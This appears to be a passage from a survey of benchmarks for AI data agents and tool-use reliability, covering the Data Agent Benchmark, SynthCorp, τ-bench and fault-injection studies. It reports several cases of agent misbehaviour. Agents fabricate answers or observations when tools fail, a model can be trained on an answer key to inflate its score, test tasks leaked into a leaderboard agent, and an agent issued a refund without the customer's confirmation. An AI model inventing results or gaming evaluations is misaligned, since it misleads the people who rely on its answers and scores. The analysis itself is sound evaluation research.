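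Training an agent on the benchmark's own questions can hide the points it loses to errors in the answer key. If the agent learns to repeat the key's mistakes 90% of the time, its score rises from 85.5% to 94.5%, although it answers no more questions correctly. This is a practical risk with ToolQA, because a mistake in a template's program would appear in both the training questions and the test.

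## What changes when the data is spread over several messy databases?

Each ToolQA question draws on a single source, and the agent seldom has to clean the data. In a company, the facts needed to answer one question are often spread across several databases set up by different departments, and a customer may have a different identifier in each. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, built the Data Agent Benchmark to test agents on such data. The best of the three agents they tested answered 57% of the questions correctly.

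### Six companies and four difficulties

The researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, first spent about two months studying six companies that were building data agents. The companies work in technology, finance, food services, online retail, business software and healthcare. Each company described the questions its users ask, where it keeps the data, which identifiers link the tables, and how an analyst would find the answers by hand.

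One company sells project-management software. It keeps customers in PostgreSQL (a database of tables), invoices in MongoDB (which stores records as documents instead of rows) and sales accounts in Salesforce. To match sales accounts to existing customers, an analyst has to compare company names, ignore endings such as "Inc", and recognise that "IBM" and "International Business Machines" are the same firm. To list the deals "at risk", the analyst needs the company's own definition, which includes deals due to close within 30 days with a probability below 50%.

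Ma and colleagues found four difficulties across the six companies:

- One question may need several database systems, which have different query languages.
- The same thing may have differently written identifiers in different databases.
- The value an agent needs may be somewhere in a passage of free text, where an ordinary database filter can't reach it.
- Some questions require domain knowledge that the data doesn't contain. For example, an analyst measures a share's volatility from prices adjusted for splits and dividends.

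The benchmark leaves out two kinds of question that were common in the study. Open-ended questions, such as why sales are falling, have no single right answer, and questions that rely on live outside services have answers that keep changing.

### Making clean data messy

The companies' data is private, so Ma and colleagues took public data, which is usually clean, and damaged it in the ways the companies had described. Their main example is a set of Amazon books and reviews:

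1. They started with two tables, one with a row for each book and one with a row for each review.
2. They deleted the columns for a book's publication date, publisher and language. GPT-4o rewrote a free-text column called `details` so that its sentences mention these values.
3. They altered the identifiers. A book that is `bid_123` in the first table is `bref_123` in the second, and the two columns have different names, `book_id` and `purchase_id`.
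4. They put the books in PostgreSQL and the reviews in SQLite, a different database system.
5. They wrote a description of both databases and a separate file of hints about the damage. One hint points out that `book_id` and `purchase_id` refer to the same books.

One question asks for the English-language books in the "Literature & Fiction" category with an average rating of exactly 5.0. On the original data, a short SQL query could answer it. After the changes, the agent has to fetch the books from PostgreSQL, work out each book's language from a sentence, and fetch the reviews from SQLite. It then has to strip the prefixes from the identifiers, match the two sets of records in a program and compute the averages. Ma and colleagues computed the correct answer, a list of 15 titles, from the original data, so it doesn't depend on how the data is cleaned.

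The prefixes in the book data follow one rule, which an agent can discover from a few rows. Identifiers in the data on US government contracts are harder to match. Some received one of thousands of invented prefixes, such as `FY2023_` or `DOD-`. In others, a program replaced characters with similar-looking ones, such as 0 with O, with a probability of about 0.1 for each character, separately in each table. If an identifier has ten characters that could be swapped, its two copies agree at any one position with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and at all ten with probability 0.82¹⁰, or about 14%. An agent that looked for exact matches would miss about 86% of such identifiers. If it noticed the swaps, it could undo them by changing every O to 0 in both tables, and doing the same for the other pairs of characters.

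The contract amounts are text as well. The same sum may appear as 1500000, as 1.5M, in words, or as "$1,050,000 + $450,000".

The current version of the benchmark has 104 questions about 17 datasets in four database systems (PostgreSQL, MongoDB, SQLite and DuckDB). Every question needs at least two databases. Of the questions, 76 involve mismatched identifiers, 87 involve values embedded in text, and 64 require domain knowledge. A customer service dataset spans six databases, and a stock market dataset has 2,754 tables. Each dataset took about 50 hours of work. Two of the researchers solved every question independently and reworded any whose meaning they disagreed about.

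### Three agents, five attempts at each question

Ma and colleagues tested three models. They ran OpenAI's model in Codex and Anthropic's in Claude Code, the companies' own coding harnesses, and wrote a ReAct harness with four tools for Google's model. Each agent received the question, the description and the hints, and attempted every question five times. The researchers cut off network access so that agents couldn't download the undamaged data. In the table, pass@1 is the ordinary success rate, and the cost covers all 520 attempts.

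| Model | Harness | pass@1 | Cost | Tool calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 57% | $484 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | ReAct | 52% | $294 | 24.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 48% | $705 | 30.3 |

These are averages over datasets, so a question in the smallest dataset, with two questions, counts six and a half times as much as one in the largest, with 13. All three agents scored 93% on the book reviews but between 8% and 18% on a collection of software vulnerabilities. That collection accounted for about a third of the total cost because the agents read large amounts of its 95 megabytes of text.

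No agent solved any of the three patent questions in 45 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 later solved one of them once, in a run without the description or hints.

GPT-5.5 usually wrote one large program that inspected the databases, queried them and computed the answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the same work into many small commands. Ma and colleagues conclude that larger programs are cheaper. But the models also differ in price and ran in different harnesses, so the comparison doesn't show that a given model would save money by writing larger programs.

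### Why did the hints make so little difference?

Ma and colleagues repeated the test without the hints. Average scores moved by four points or less, and two of the three went up. The averages hide large changes in single datasets:

| Dataset | GPT-5.5, hints | No hints | Gemini 3.1 Pro, hints | No hints | Claude Sonnet 4.6, hints | No hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music sales | 67% | 27% | 73% | 27% | 13% | 0% |
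| Yelp | 66% | 91% | 63% | 66% | 60% | 66% |
| Government contracts | 50% | 38% | 40% | 42% | 34% | 40% |
| All 17 datasets | 57% | 58% | 52% | 48% | 48% | 50% |

The hints helped a great deal on the music dataset, which lists the same song in several ways. On other datasets they could do harm, because one file of hints covers a whole dataset and some of its warnings don't apply to a given question. On one customer-service question, an agent had the right answer, then read a hint about damaged identifiers that was meant for other questions and changed its answer to a wrong one. Without the hints, it solved that question in two of five attempts.

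In the study by Shen and colleagues, each guide that raised ToolQA scores explained a procedure for one kind of question. The hints in the Data Agent Benchmark mostly describe a problem and leave the agent to work out a remedy, which is often the hard part. For the government contracts, the hints led Gemini 3.1 Pro to make about 49 tool calls per attempt instead of 23, but its score was slightly lower.

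Without the database descriptions or the hints, the agents scored two to five points lower than with the full instructions. They made three to nine more tool calls per attempt and found most of the schema themselves.

### Wrong programs and wrong plans

Two of the researchers read 30 failed attempts at the book questions and defined failure types. GPT-5 then sorted 196 failed attempts into these types, one attempt for each question that an agent had got wrong. The researchers later had GPT-5.4 label the same attempts again.

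| Failure | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong implementation | 57% | 44% | The agent looks for a publication year and takes 1932 from a book's ISBN, although the book came out in 2004 |
| Wrong plan | 31% | 42% | The agent averages the books' average ratings, while the reference answer averages all the reviews |
| Wrong data | 11% | 13% | The agent looks for a book's language in the `description` column, but it is in `details` |
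| No real attempt | 1% | 1% | The agent refuses without calling a tool |

One researcher checked 30 of GPT-5's labels by hand and found that 20 (67%) matched exactly, 3 matched partly and 7 differed. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.42 and 0.46 for the two models' labels on the three main types. Both models and the human reviewer found wrong data much less often than a wrong plan or implementation, so that result is fairly reliable. The split between plan and implementation errors is less reliable, because the gap between them was 26 points in GPT-5's labels and only 2 in GPT-5.4's.

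Some of the plans marked wrong may follow reasonable readings of the question. The book question in the table asks which decade of publication has the highest average rating. Suppose a decade has one book with 2 reviews averaging 5.0 and another with 98 reviews averaging 4.0. The average over books is 4.5 and the average over reviews is 4.02. The question doesn't specify which average to use, so an agent that averaged over books was marked wrong for using a different definition, as could happen with ToolQA's delayed flights.

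Many of the implementation errors come from regular expressions, the text-matching patterns that agents write and run on every record. In a set of cancer records, one agent's pattern for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE". The patent records give dates in forms such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019", and no agent wrote patterns that covered them all. A language model could read such phrases easily, but only Claude Sonnet 4.6 called one to extract values, and only for news articles. Ma and colleagues suggest giving agents ready-made tools for this, such as a date parser.

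Husain (2026) adds that agents often wrote a plan first and kept to it even after the data contradicted it. The source, *Evals for Data Agents*, is a note on a talk by Shreya Shankar, one of the benchmark's creators.

Agents' errors on messy databases look different from those of ToolQA's agents in 2023, which mostly passed wrong arguments to tools and often searched the wrong source. Faulty code overlaps with wrong arguments, because the code an agent sends to a Python tool is also an argument. But a wrong column name in a ToolQA filter makes the call fail, so the agent can try again, while a text-matching pattern that mistakes part of an ISBN for a year runs without an error and returns a believable number.

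Choosing the right source is also easier in the Data Agent Benchmark, because the agent receives only the databases that belong to the question's dataset. *DSABench* (2026) tests that choice directly. Each of its 815 tasks offers between 11 and 166 candidate databases, 66 on average, and requires about three of them. The 11% share of wrong-data errors in the Data Agent Benchmark therefore doesn't show that agents could find the right databases in a large company.

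### What newer agents have scored

Newer models have replaced all three that Ma and colleagues tested, and scores on the public leaderboard are much higher. An early version of the leaderboard page, EPIC Data Lab's *Data Agent Benchmark*, listed 54 questions about 12 datasets and required at least five attempts at each question.

*Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (Torres and Mills, September 2026) reports a score of 94.7% on those 54 questions, the highest of 40 entries. Its system learns in advance which columns and records in each dataset play common roles, such as "customer identifier", even if one database names the column `buyer_id` and another `customer_id`. For each question, it identifies the roles involved and passes only the matching evidence to the agent.

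The same harness without the learned part scored 84.1% with Claude Opus 5. The benchmark's reference agent, which used the older Claude Opus 4.6, scored 55.5%. So about 29 of the 39 points between the reference agent and the full system came from the newer model and different harness, and about 10 came from the learned part. The full system must have solved at least some of the patent questions, because scoring zero on one of the 12 datasets would have limited its average to 91.7%.

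The 94.7% is not comparable with GPT-5.5's 57%, because Ma and colleagues later added five datasets with ten questions each. Averaging their published scores over the old and new datasets separately gives:

| Model | 12 original datasets (54 questions) | 5 added datasets (50 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 43% |

On the same questions, the lead over GPT-5.5 is therefore about 32 points. The added datasets were harder for all three models, and even a system that does very well on the original questions could lose many points on them.

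A system may also score well on a public set of 54 questions because it has been adapted to them. *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (2026) guards against this by splitting the questions. GPT-5.6 Sol studies earlier attempts at 12 of them, one from each dataset, and writes advice for the agent. The researchers then test the advice on the other 42 questions, so it can't contain their answers. This test doesn't measure how an agent copes with an unfamiliar database, because both groups of questions use the same 12 datasets.

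### SynthCorp: generating the company as well

A fixed set of questions becomes less useful as models improve. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google that generates new companies, with their data and questions, on demand. The system simulates events in each company's history, and these events make the data messy.

A user describes a business and chooses the difficulties to test. In the paper's example, a language model proposes events for a 14-day simulation of a coffee shop. Some events are routine, such as daily sales, while others change how the shop keeps its data. On day 3 the shop starts recording customers' choice of milk, and on day 10 it starts ringing up staff drinks at $0.

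The user reviews the events before anything runs. A compiler turns each event into a program made of 12 kinds of simple operations, such as creating a table, adding rows or writing a document. A scheduler then places the events on a calendar and the system runs them in order.

The resulting data resembles what a real company might leave behind. The sales table has a milk column that is blank for the first two days, an old copy of the table is stored beside the current one, and memos explain both changes. To compute the average price of a sale, an agent has to find the memo about staff drinks and exclude them. The system also logs every operation, but the tested agents never see the log.

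Zhang and colleagues generated seven companies in retail, music, banking, logistics and insurance. The smallest has 11 tables and the largest about 1,400. About 80% of the 256 tasks require the agent to combine a database query with a document or with the data catalog, an index of the tables and business terms.

### How SynthCorp checks its reference answers

Each task has a reference program, usually an SQL query, whose result is the reference answer. Several language models independently write queries for the question. If their answers differ, one model defends the current program, others argue against it by citing events in the log, and another model decides. The debate lasts at most five rounds and ends early if two rounds in a row reach the same decision. If a question has two possible readings given the log, the system adds words to rule one out.

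A program then audits the result against the log. For example, it checks that the query reads the current table and not an old copy, and that its filters match the rules that generated the data. It discards tasks that fail. If none of the checks apply to a task, it can stay in the benchmark with the label "unverified".

In one task, the log helped correct the reference answer. The task was to count, among other things, the Bronze members in a chain's loyalty scheme on 21 August. An event on 26 August changed members' levels and overwrote the old ones in the main table. The first reference program read that table and counted 880 Bronze members. The debating models found the event in the log and switched to a table of past levels, which gives 826. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 880 in all 12 attempts. Someone who had only the final database and saw a strong model agree with the first program would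 probably have kept the wrong answer.

### Three models with four levels of context

Zhang and colleagues tested a small open model (Gemma 4 26B), a large open model (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and Claude Opus 5.5 in four settings, running each model three times on every task. In the first setting, the model received the question and the schema and wrote one query, with a second try if the query failed to run. In the second, it also received the document that best matched the question. In the last two, it worked as an agent, with search tools in one and direct access to the files and a command line in the other.

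| Model | Schema only | Schema and one document | Agent with search tools | Agent with files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 33.3% | 42.3% | 54.6% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 41.9% | 56.2% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 71.2% | 86.6% | 88.8% |

One document raised scores by 9 to 17 points and added at most 1,500 tokens per attempt. Searching raised them by another 12 to 20 points. The effect was largest where the documents contained the rules. At the music store, for example, revenue excludes purchases by test accounts, a rule the schema doesn't show. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 15.5% there with the schema alone and 94.0% as an agent with files.

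At the mid-sized retailer, the same model scored 77.4% with the schema alone and at most 84.9% with more context. Zhang and colleagues had asked for difficulties caused by schema changes there, but only 2 of the 21 tasks with a difficulty came from those changes, and the rest came from routine events. At the largest retailer, the figure was 47 of 48, so the system doesn't always produce many tasks of the kind its user wants.

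More than half of the failed attempts by DeepSeek and Claude Opus 5.5 as agents with files had the right numbers in the wrong format, for example names instead of identifiers. Counting these attempts as correct raises the two scores to 90% and 94%. Zhang and colleagues treat this agreement with the reference answers as confirmation that those answers are right. The log is better evidence, because models can make the same mistake, as they did with the loyalty scheme.

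The remaining failures had three main causes. Agents missed a second rule after finding the first, queried an outdated or partial table, or filtered by incomplete dates or codes.

### Real data made messy, or a generated world?

Both benchmarks have a reliable source of reference answers because their builders created the disorder themselves. Ma and colleagues kept the clean data, and SynthCorp has the log. But each benchmark can contain only the kinds of disorder that its builders thought of or caused by accident.

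The values in the Data Agent Benchmark are mostly real, and the study of six companies supports its choice of difficulties. The way it makes the data messy is less realistic. A real company might write its contract numbers in three or four ways, but it is unlikely to use thousands of different prefixes. Adding a dataset takes a week or more of skilled work. The source data is also public, so models may have seen it in training.

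Building and running each SynthCorp company took between about 21 minutes and 12 hours of computing. A developer can make a new one whenever models have learned the old ones. The old tables and missing values in each company's data have causes that a careful agent can trace. However, the documents are unusually helpful. In the tasks that depend on documents, 91% of the required facts name the exact table, column or code, and 93% of the documents contain pieces of SQL, which real policy memos seldom do.

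The generated values are also less realistic. At the largest retailer, from the eighth day onward, at least 82% of each day's receipts carry the time 6:00 a.m., so a question about the busiest hour would have an absurd answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that such details matter little because the difficulty is in finding the right table and the right definition, which is true of their own tasks. But much of the difficulty in the Data Agent Benchmark comes from the values, such as dates and amounts written in many different ways. An agent could do well in SynthCorp without being able to handle such values.

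SynthCorp's agents also query only SQLite databases, so they don't have to combine systems with different query languages. SynthCorp would be more useful to a team with tidy tables but scattered business rules, and the Data Agent Benchmark to a team whose records don't match across departments.

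## Do these scores measure reliable tool use?

These scores only partly measure reliable tool use. ToolQA's standard score is the share of questions an agent answers correctly in one attempt, when the tools work and every question has an answer in the data. Someone who depends on an agent also needs to know whether it would give the same answer if asked again, what it does when a database stops responding, and whether it reports that the data doesn't contain the answer.

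### The parts of reliability

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power measure more than an average success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents, dividing reliability into consistency (the same behaviour on repeated runs), robustness (coping with changed conditions), predictability (confidence that matches actual success) and safety (limited harm when something goes wrong).

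ToolQA's agents only read data, so the main harm they can do is to give a wrong answer that someone believes. For questions like ToolQA's, reliability comes down to four requirements:

| Requirement | What it means for the question about flight DL1575 | Does ToolQA's score measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Being right every time | The agent answers -10 in all five attempts, not in three | No, the agent gets one attempt |
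| Coping with faulty or changed tools | If the database times out, the agent tries again. If someone renames the `ArrDelay` column, the agent finds the new name | No, nobody breaks or changes the tools |
| Admitting that the data has no answer | Asked for the ticket price, the agent replies that the table has no prices | No, every question has an answer |
| Not inventing results | If no tool returns the delays, the agent doesn't make them up | Barely. An invented number usually leads to a wrong answer, but so does an honest mistake |

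### At least one success, or success every time?

To measure consistency, a tester runs the agent n times on the same question and counts the successes, c. From these counts, the tester can estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is 0 if b is larger than a. The tester then averages the results over all questions.

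Suppose an agent succeeds in three of five attempts, and k is 2. Five attempts form ten pairs. One pair has two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Three pairs have two successes, so pass^2 is 3/10 = 0.3. The success rate, pass@1, is 0.6. Squaring it gives 0.36, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average, because good luck in the five attempts raises the square more than equally bad luck lowers it.

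Agents with the same pass@1 can differ greatly on pass@k and pass^k. For example, two agents could both average 60% on 100 questions. If one always solves the same 60 and fails the other 40, its pass@8 and pass^8 are both 60%. If the other has a 60% chance of solving each question, its pass@8 is 99.9% and its pass^8 is 0.6⁸, or 1.7%. In general, if p is an agent's average success rate, its true pass^k lies between pᵏ and p.

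Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* for customer service agents. They point out that pass@k suits tasks such as programming, where tests can pick out the one attempt that worked. Most questions about data are closer to customer service, because a person who receives five different averages for an airport's delays usually can't tell which is correct.

The Data Agent Benchmark reports pass@k. Its best agent has a pass@5 of 70%, which means that it solved about 70% of the questions at least once in five attempts (averaged over datasets). The benchmark does not report pass^5, the share of questions solved in all five attempts. Since the agent's pass@1 is 57%, its pass^5 could be anywhere from about 5% to 54%. It would be near 5% if the agent solved almost all of the questions it solved at least once in four of the five attempts, and near 54% if it solved most of them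 every time and the rest only once.

### τ-bench: the same request, eight times

In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from a customer simulated by GPT-4. The benchmark has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent receives a written policy and tools that read and change the company's records. One customer, for example, wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but the shop's rules allow only one of the two.

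At the end of the conversation, a program checks that the database matches the one correct final state and that the agent's messages contain the required information, such as a refund amount. The agent can reach that state by any route. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could pass this check and still break the policy, for example by issuing a refund without asking the customer to confirm.

GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 tests, solved 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight of eight attempts, was below 25% on the shop tasks. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally.

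Some of this inconsistency comes from the conversation, because the simulated customer words the request differently each time. Repeated attempts at a ToolQA question would all start from the same words, so they would test only the variation from the agent and its tools.

Repeated attempts can also expose faulty tasks. Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo more than 40 times on each shop task and checked the tasks it rarely or never solved, but errors remained in the benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues use only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, citing a 2025 review that found wrong reference answers or ambiguous instructions in the other 24.

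Newer models score far higher. GPT-5.5 has an accuracy of 79.5% on those 26 tasks, according to *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* on Princeton University's results site. A successor, τ²-bench, adds a telecommunications domain in which the customer also uses tools. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. At 99.3%, even pass^8 would be at least 94%, so that domain now barely distinguishes the best models.

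The Princeton leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* removed an agent in December 2025 because test tasks had leaked into the agent's worked examples.

### T1-Bench: both measures side by side

*T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports pass@3 and pass^3 for 12 models. In its 525 scenarios, simulated customers search for and book flights, hotels, restaurants and other services. Some scenarios combine several services.

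| Model | pass@3 | pass^3 | pass^3 as a share of pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 61.3% | 41.1% | 67% |
| Gemma4-E2B | 56.0% | 28.4% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.7% | 34.5% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.6% | 8.6% | 23% |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-20B have almost the same pass@3, but GPT-5.4's pass^3 is more than twice as high. Gemma4-E2B scores higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on pass@3 but lower on pass^3. A ranking by pass@3 alone would not show either difference.

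The published percentages all correspond to whole numbers of scenarios out of 525, which suggests that Winata and colleagues ran each scenario three times. If so, GPT-5.4 solved 194 scenarios at least once and 110 of those, a little more than half, every time.

The low absolute scores may understate how well the agents use tools, because a conversation passes only if it includes every tool call in the reference solution, with the right arguments and identical outputs. An agent that solves the task in another valid way fails, which may be one reason why GPT-5.4 trails much smaller models. A language-model judge rated GPT-5.4's conversations almost as helpful and coherent as Gemma4-31B's. A Gemma model also plays the customer in every test, which could favour the other Gemma models. In the ten scenarios that combine 8 or 11 services, every model scored zero on both measures.

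### Have newer models become more consistent?

Rabanser and colleagues tested this with 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on the 26 airline tasks and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test that involves web browsing and files. They turned off random word choice in the models that allowed it. Results still varied, partly because rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic depend on how the server groups requests.

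Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²,

where p̂ is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task that it solves three times out of five scores 0.04. Two features affect how to read it. An agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent, so the number means little without the accuracy. And an agent that succeeds by the toss of a coin would average 0.2, not 0, because five tosses seldom split evenly.

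GPT-5.5's outcome consistency on the airline tasks is 0.829. If all five attempts at each task counted, about five to seven of the 26 tasks had mixed results. Across the 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency remained low and that overall reliability improved only slightly in 24 months, though somewhat more on the airline tasks than on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

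### How precise is a score on 100 questions?

A single score is also uncertain because the benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have asked. ToolQA has 100 questions in most domains at each level. If an agent scores 50%, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.098,

or about ten points either way. This assumes that the results are independent. ToolQA's 100 hard flight questions, which come from ten templates, count as only about 18 independent ones at a correlation of 0.5, and the margin grows to about 23 points.

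Generating more ToolQA questions from the same templates adds only limited information. With ten templates and a correlation of ρ between results on questions from the same template, the number of effectively independent questions can never exceed 10/ρ, which is 20 when ρ is 0.5. Ten thousand questions from ten templates would therefore be hardly more informative than 100 from the same ten. A hundred templates with one question each would give 100 independent questions.

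Repeating each question helps only if the agent is inconsistent. The variance of an average score over Q questions with n attempts each is

V_between / Q + V_within / (Qn),

where V_between measures how much the success rate differs between questions and V_within how much results vary between attempts at the same question. Take 100 independent questions and an average score of 50%. If the agent always solves half of them and never the other half, V_within is zero, and five attempts leave the margin at ten points. If it has an even chance on every question, V_between is zero, and five attempts cut the margin to about four points.

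Repeated attempts mainly show how consistent an agent is, and a more precise average requires new kinds of question. On the airline tasks, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 79.5% over five attempts at each task, but because there are only 26 tasks, the margin of error is somewhere between 7 and 16 points.

### When tools fail or mislead

Unlike ToolQA's small set, real collections of tools may contain near-duplicates, outdated descriptions and services that are temporarily down. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, took 199 tasks from five existing benchmarks, API-Bank among them, and disturbed them in 22 ways. They based each disturbance on a documented failure, such as a bug report for widely used agent software. The disturbances fall into four groups:

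- Changes of wording add typing errors to the request, or rephrase the request or a tool's description.
- Similar tools add a second tool with the same name or a similar function.
- Misleading labels make the wrong tool look cheaper or faster. For example, a tool's name may end in "_Budget" although its description lists a higher cost.
- Tool errors replace the result of the agent's first call with a timeout, a server error, a refused login, a rate limit, garbled output or a message that a parameter is no longer valid.

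The table shows accuracy on the undisturbed tasks and the change under each kind of disturbance, in percentage points.

| Model | Undisturbed | Wording | Similar tools | Misleading labels | Tool errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoopTool-32B | 77.9% | -3 | -12 | -51 | -40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4% | -2 | -10 | -37 | -38 |
| o4-mini | 70.9% | -5 | -16 | -33 | -28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3% | -2 | -17 | -41 | -29 |
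| ToolRL, 3B | 63.8% | -2 | -14 | -45 | -32 |
| Same recipe, trained on disturbed tasks | 64.3% | -1 | -15 | -33 | -23 |

The margin of error on each change in accuracy is about seven points, so the small losses from wording could be zero. The losses from misleading labels and tool errors are far too large to be chance. Larger models did better on the undisturbed tasks but did not reliably lose less accuracy when the tasks were disturbed. A model's accuracy on undisturbed tasks is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles disturbances.

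The last two rows compare models that started from the same 3-billion-parameter model. Training on disturbed tasks reduced the losses from misleading labels and from tool errors, although the training data contained no tool errors. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to greater persistence. After an error, the ordinary ToolRL model gave up and replied in text in 47% of its failures, compared with 34% for the model trained on disturbed tasks.

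### Why do two studies of faults disagree?

Rabanser and colleagues also injected faults, and most of their models lost little or no accuracy. GPT-5.5 lost none on the airline tasks, but it lost about 8% of its accuracy when the names and formats that its tools used were changed.

Rabanser and colleagues tested leading models, while Zhou and colleagues mostly tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In AgentRobustBench, every disturbed task begins with a failed call and the agent has one turn to recover. Rabanser and colleagues set a 20% chance of a fault and let the agent carry on with the task, so it had more chances to try again. The two studies' findings are compatible, but only those of Rabanser and colleagues are much use for judging the leading models of 2026.

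AgentRobustBench's rule for a successful recovery is also debatable, because the agent gets credit only if it calls the correct tool again. That is sensible after a timeout, but the same call would probably fail again after a refused login, and an agent told that a parameter is no longer valid has good reason to change its arguments. Zhou and colleagues report that 53% of ToolRL's failures were wrong calls, typically to the same tool with slightly altered arguments, but they do not separate reasonable adjustments from mistakes.

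An agent that replies "the tool seems to have failed; please try again later" also gets no credit. That reply is honest, but it is unhelpful if a second call would have worked. A good agent would retry a few times and report the failure if they all fail. A test would need both temporary and permanent faults to reward this behavior.

### Agents trained where tools always work

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) did include permanent faults. They trained two versions of an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 6,050 invented tasks about places and simple calculations, with tools that always worked. One version learned by imitating correct solutions, and the other by trial and error, with a reward for a right answer in the right format. The researchers then changed the environment and tested both versions on 880 tasks.

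In the tool redirection test, a tool returns a message that it is obsolete and gives the name of its replacement. In the fatal error test, a necessary tool fails and there is no alternative, so the only right response is to say that the task is impossible. The table shows results for the imitation-trained agent and for one whose training also included disturbed examples. The redirection columns give the change in accuracy from the undisturbed baseline, in percentage points.

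| Training steps | Redirection, ordinary training | Redirection, with disturbed examples | Admits a fatal error, ordinary training | Admits a fatal error, with disturbed examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | -48.2 | +26.5 | 0.3% | 99.3% |
| 400 | -45.4 | +4.9 | 0.0% | 97.8% |
| 600 | -46.4 | -2.9 | 0.1% | 99.6% |
| 800 | -45.3 | -5.3 | 0.2% | 99.6% |

The base model's score fell by only 8.5 points under redirection, and it reported 12.2% of the fatal errors. Imitation training in an error-free environment therefore made the agent worse at handling redirection and at reporting fatal errors. The version trained by trial and error usually followed the redirection, but it also seldom reported that a task was impossible.

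When Lv and colleagues trained the agent only on recoverable faults, it coped with redirection but admitted just 1.7% of fatal errors. When they trained it only on impossible tasks, it admitted 99.2% of fatal errors but lost 36.5 points under redirection. Recovering from a fault and recognising that a task is impossible therefore appear to be separate skills.

The near-perfect rates come from a small model in a simple, artificial setting. They also count only impossible tasks, so they do not measure how often the agent wrongly gives up on a solvable one. The result still matters for ToolQA, because an agent trained on its generated questions also learns from tasks in which the tools work and every question has an answer.

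### Inventing an answer, or admitting there is none

The two agents that Lv and colleagues trained in the faultless environment handled fatal errors differently. The imitation-trained agent treated the error message like an ordinary result and gave an unsupported answer. The agent trained by trial and error often noted that the tool was unavailable but made up an answer anyway. Lv and colleagues trace this to the reward, which assumed that every problem had a solution.

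GPT-3.5 also made up observations in the 2023 ToolQA tests. A grader that checks only final answers can't distinguish these inventions from other errors, and it gives full marks if the invented answer happens to be right.

ToolQA's grading gives an agent no reason to admit that it doesn't know, since "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, an admission earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. An agent that thinks its answer has a chance p of being right should then give it only if

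p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ / (1 + λ).

If there is no penalty for wrong answers, the agent should always guess. With a penalty of 1 point, it should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 4 points, only if it is more than 80% sure.

ClaimDB includes claims that its databases can't settle, which directly tests whether a model admits that it lacks the evidence. ToolQA could easily add similar questions by restoring the templates that Zhuang and colleagues discarded for lack of data, with "the data does not contain the answer" as the reference answer. These questions would show whether an agent notices that the data is missing, and mixing them with answerable ones would penalise an agent that refuses too readily.

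Even on answerable questions, an agent's confidence is useful if it shows which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. They measured calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches the actual success rate, and discrimination, which is whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA.

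For GPT-5.5 on the airline tasks, discrimination is 0.72, meaning that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Checking only the low-confidence answers would therefore catch some errors and miss others.

Wrong reference answers distort these measures too. When Rabanser and colleagues compared all 50 airline tasks with the 26 verified ones, calibration looked better on the verified tasks. If a reference answer is wrong, an agent that is confident and correct can be marked wrong and so look overconfident. ToolQA's known errors would have the same effect.

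### How many calls does a right answer take?

ToolQA gives an agent that answers the DL1575 question with one SQL query the same score as one that needs forty calls. *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 191 tasks with the same harness and tools. People listed the facts and intermediate results that could help solve each task, and a program checked which calls obtained something new from the list or prepared for a call that did.

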